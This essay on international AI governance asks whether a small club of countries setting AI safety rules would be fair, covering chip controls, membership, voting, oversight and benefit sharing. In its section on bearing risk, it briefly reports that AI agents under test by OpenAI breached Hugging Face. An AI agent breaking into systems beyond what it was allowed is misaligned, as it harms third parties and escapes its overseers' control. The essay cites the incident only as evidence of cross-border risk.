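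They gained a voice but little power, because the panel may not recommend policies or consider military AI, and the Dialogue makes no binding rules. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that governments did not share a starting point on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them in their statements, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not. The statements also contained little about where governments might prevent AI from threatening peace or security.

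### Bearing the risk without writing the rules

A country with no frontier developer can still suffer from another country's mistakes. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, and warned that a local failure could spread across borders (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Yet the countries most exposed to others' decisions would have little part in founding most of the proposed clubs. MIRI's draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge, and Forethought's project would begin with nine rich countries.

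Defenders of a club can reply that these countries have no say now either. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A club would at least restrain the developers who create the danger, and a country with no such developers would give up little in return. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that weak states usually have less to fear from powerful states inside an international institution than from powerful states that no institution constrains.

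This is a good reply for rules on safety testing or limits on training, since a small country benefits when others follow them. It is less convincing for chip controls, which could determine whether that country can build an AI industry.

### Safety as a pretext

Chip restrictions that prevent a rival from building dangerous AI also hold back its economy and its army. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these effects the club's founders care about most, and recent experience gives them reason to be suspicious. American chip rules depend on where the chips will go, not on whether the buyer tests its models. In negotiations over a steel club, the United States wanted to exclude China even though cleaner Chinese steel was an obvious environmental goal.

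O'Keefe suggests that a chip club could at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western governments kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. COCOM may be a practical model for coordinating exports, but copying it is a poor way to persuade Beijing that the club's purpose is safety.

A rule can be useful even if its supporters have selfish motives. DuPont hoped to profit from replacing CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer. Outsiders can also judge a club's purpose by its conduct. If the purpose is safety, the founders should accept the standard themselves and admit a rival that meets it.

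Buchanan and Keohane call this kind of consistency institutional integrity. They cite research by Randall Stone showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. An AI club would have the same problem if it refused chips to China for failing to test a model but overlooked an untested American one. The US government would struggle to prove its good faith today because in 2025 it revoked the order behind its own emerging safety rules.

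### The power to switch members off

A country that relies on the club's models has to trust whoever can turn them off. In June 2026 an American directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone, including users in allied countries. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence would extend this power to machines in a member's own data centres.

Many countries already depend on American chips and models and have little protection against sudden decisions by the US government. A club could limit that government's discretion. O'Keefe expects that allies may want formal procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states".

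When a country fails an American aviation audit, its airlines can't add new routes but can keep their existing flights. A club could similarly stop selling new chips to a member that broke the rules but leave its ordinary AI services running, so that the penalty wouldn't shut down its hospitals. The club would still need an emergency power to halt a dangerous training run, but that power could require the approval of several governments and expire after a few days.

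These procedures would help only if the leading country obeyed them, because the main companies would still be subject to its laws. Members might therefore want AI they could run themselves. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the Dialogue that open-source AI gives developing countries technology they can adapt to local needs (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). If the club restricted open-weight models for safety reasons, its poorer members would become more dependent on its leaders.

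### Weakening the UN or provoking a rival

Diplomats and ministers have limited time, and they may neglect a universal body if a smaller one controls something valuable. The evidence from climate policy is mixed. Many participants in the UN talks at first strongly opposed American initiatives such as the Asia-Pacific Partnership, which they saw as an attempt to move negotiations elsewhere. The partnership closed after five years with little discernible effect on emissions. But in November 2014, after nine months of private talks, the United States and China announced an agreement on emissions that many observers thought improved the chances of success at the Paris conference a year later. Falkner concludes that small groups can give universal negotiations momentum.

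The two kinds of body could also do different jobs for AI. The UN panel can assess the evidence for every government, but it cannot enforce a standard. A club could use the panel's findings when it updates its rules. The panel appears to have some independence, since its members serve in a personal capacity and the UN does not review or approve its conclusions.

A rival bloc is harder to avoid, and China has already founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the broader split. No safety club exists yet, so one cannot have caused this division. A club could make it worse by excluding China on political grounds, or give both sides a reason to cooperate by offering China a fair way in. Rival alliances have not ended universal discussion, as the high attendance at the UN Dialogue shows, though attending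 a two-day conference is easy.

### Making membership fairer

Four reforms could answer some of these objections, but each has costs.

#### Open accession

The club could publish its admission standard and admit any country that met it. O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to follow the rules, but does not settle whether non-democracies could join. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war agreement that led to the World Trade Organization, suggests that a small club can grow. It began with 23 countries, and by April 2015 the trading system had 161 members.

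Published criteria can still be unfair, because the founders could write requirements that only rich countries can meet. Song said that developing countries commonly lack the ability to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety or help set standards. If every member needed a world-class testing institute, the club would exclude countries that pose almost no risk.

A better standard would set heavier requirements for countries with more AI development. A country with no large data centres might have to report its chip imports and allow inspectors to look for undeclared computing. It would need a capable testing agency only once companies there began to train frontier models. Ideally, a committee would decide admissions by applying the criteria, so that a founder could not block a qualified rival for other reasons.

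#### Seats for countries without frontier AI

The political scientist Robyn Eckersley has proposed a Climate Council of eight to 23 members. It would include the countries most capable of acting, those most responsible for the problem and those most vulnerable to it. They would negotiate first and then present the result to the full membership of the UN climate convention.

A similar arrangement might work for AI, with seats for the main developers, the countries that supply their chips and a rotating group of other states. But Falkner points out that including the victims of climate change would also bring in the disagreements that had stalled the larger talks. He concludes that the conflict between good procedure and good results cannot be entirely resolved.

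A council's voting rules matter as much as who sits on it. Suppose a council has five countries with frontier AI and ten without. Under simple majority rule, the ten could set standards that the five would refuse to follow. If a decision also needs a majority of the five, the ten could still block an unfair rule but could not impose one. However, three of the frontier states, or eight of the others, could also block a necessary rule. To avoid constant deadlock, members might use this double majority for decisions on admission, suspension and benefit sharing, and let an expert committee make urgent changes to technical thresholds.

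#### Independent rulings

A government accused of breaking the rules should be able to have someone other than its competitors decide the case. Buchanan and Keohane say accountability needs a standard, information about whether an institution has met it, and people who can impose a penalty. They add that it matters who those people are. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been quite accountable, but mainly to its largest donors.

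The club could appoint a panel to publish reasoned decisions that take effect unless a large majority of members votes to overturn them. This would make it harder for a powerful country to win an exception for an ally, like the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group made for India. But members would have to prevent any single government from blocking appointments, or the panel could become unable to rule, as the World Trade Organization's appeals body has.

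Secrecy is harder to deal with. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information with a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. Outsiders reasonably assume the worst. But an AI regulator sometimes has good reason to withhold information, such as the details of a dangerous capability or a company's trade secrets. The club could let approved experts from several countries examine the full evidence and publish any disagreements. This would be less than full transparency, but it would make a false finding harder to hide.

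#### Benefit sharing

According to EJIL: Talk!, access to AI was the only recurring theme at the UN Dialogue on which governments seemed able to make commitments. The co-chairs' summary stressed the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as use it. A club that offered access and this capacity could compensate poorer members for its restrictions and give them a share of the gains.

O'Keefe argues that the countries receiving benefits should be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to offer, because their needs differ. He notes that some people in the Global South think the nuclear agency's programmes fell short of what was promised, and that the club may have to compete with Chinese technology aid with fewer conditions.

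He adds that benefit sharing must be "robust to their defection", meaning that a country should not be able to collect dangerous assets and then leave with them. The main options do very differently on this test:

| Benefit | What a departing country keeps | How much it depends on the club |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap access to models** | Nothing, once the provider ends access | Heavily |
| **Reserved computing in another member's data centre** | Its own data and results | Heavily |
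| **A model adapted to local needs** | The model, if it holds a copy | Little with a copy, heavily without one |
| **Training for regulators and engineers** | Their skills | Little |
| **Cash** | Whatever the club has already paid | Little, unless it needs regular payments |
| **Ordinary chips in its own data centres** | The chips | Little, until it needs new ones |

Benefits that are safest for the club tend to leave the recipient most dependent. Training regulators is a partial exception, because a country that left the club could keep its skilled safety inspectors with little danger to anyone. Training would also address the shortage of expertise that Song described. But training alone would not give people better medicine or higher incomes, so most countries would want other benefits too.

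Cash is the simplest option, but Nordhaus warns that members will never stop fighting over transfers. O'Keefe's plan seems to invite such fights, since each recipient could ask for a different package. But the division in Nordhaus's example is unstable because any two of the three regions can vote to change it. If changes needed unanimous consent, a region that stood to lose could block them.

The founders could therefore agree on a formula, perhaps based on population and income, that set the value of each country's share, and each country could choose the form its share took. The formula would still be difficult to negotiate, but it would stop members from reopening the division every year. It would also have to increase the total as the club grew. Unger notes that large climate clubs can become less attractive when more members share the same money.

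Benefit sharing is unlikely to persuade the countries that matter most for safety to join. Falkner doubted that rich countries would pay for large emission cuts in big developing economies that were also their competitors. American voters would probably object even more to subsidising Chinese AI. Benefit sharing can make the club fairer to countries such as Nigeria, but China would need other reasons to join.

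### A first step or a head start?

One reason to begin with a small club is speed. A UN scientific panel has warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). If a few countries can reduce a danger to everyone, waiting for about 190 governments to agree could leave the countries outside the club worse off. The GATT's founders completed five rounds of trade negotiations in its first twenty years, while membership grew slowly.

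Critics can point out that countries that joined later had to accept rules written by others. Buchanan and Keohane describe many World Trade Organization rules as quite intrusive, and cite work arguing that poor countries' consent to the 1994 trade deal was only nominal because their alternatives were so bad. Founders can also gain permanent privileges, as the five recognised nuclear powers did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

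A club may set rules even for countries that never join. Unger observes that if the United States and the European Union had agreed on a definition of clean steel, exporters elsewhere would have needed to follow it to keep selling in those markets. This has already happened with the Financial Action Task Force, whose 39 members wrote standards that led many other countries to change their laws. Its record is good evidence both that a small group can get results and that outsiders may have to live with its decisions.

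The GATT's growth may also be a poor guide to how an AI club would grow. Falkner explains that trade negotiators could offer one another fairly quick gains, whereas climate negotiators were mostly dividing up costs. An AI club falls somewhere in between, because countries that mainly want chips would have a reason to join quickly, but a country close to building the most powerful AI would be giving up something it might value more than the benefits of membership.

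A club could limit its founders' advantage by making its rules expire. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that members might periodically reaffirm the treaty that created an institution. An AI club could require all its current members to approve the standard again every five years, with newcomers voting on equal terms. It would have to update its technical limits anyway as algorithms improved.

New members could use their votes to weaken the safety rules, and a leading developer might refuse to join if it expected others to rewrite the terms. The club could reduce both risks by keeping the old standard in force until members agreed on a replacement. That would protect safety during a dispute, but it would also let the founders keep their original rules by refusing every change.
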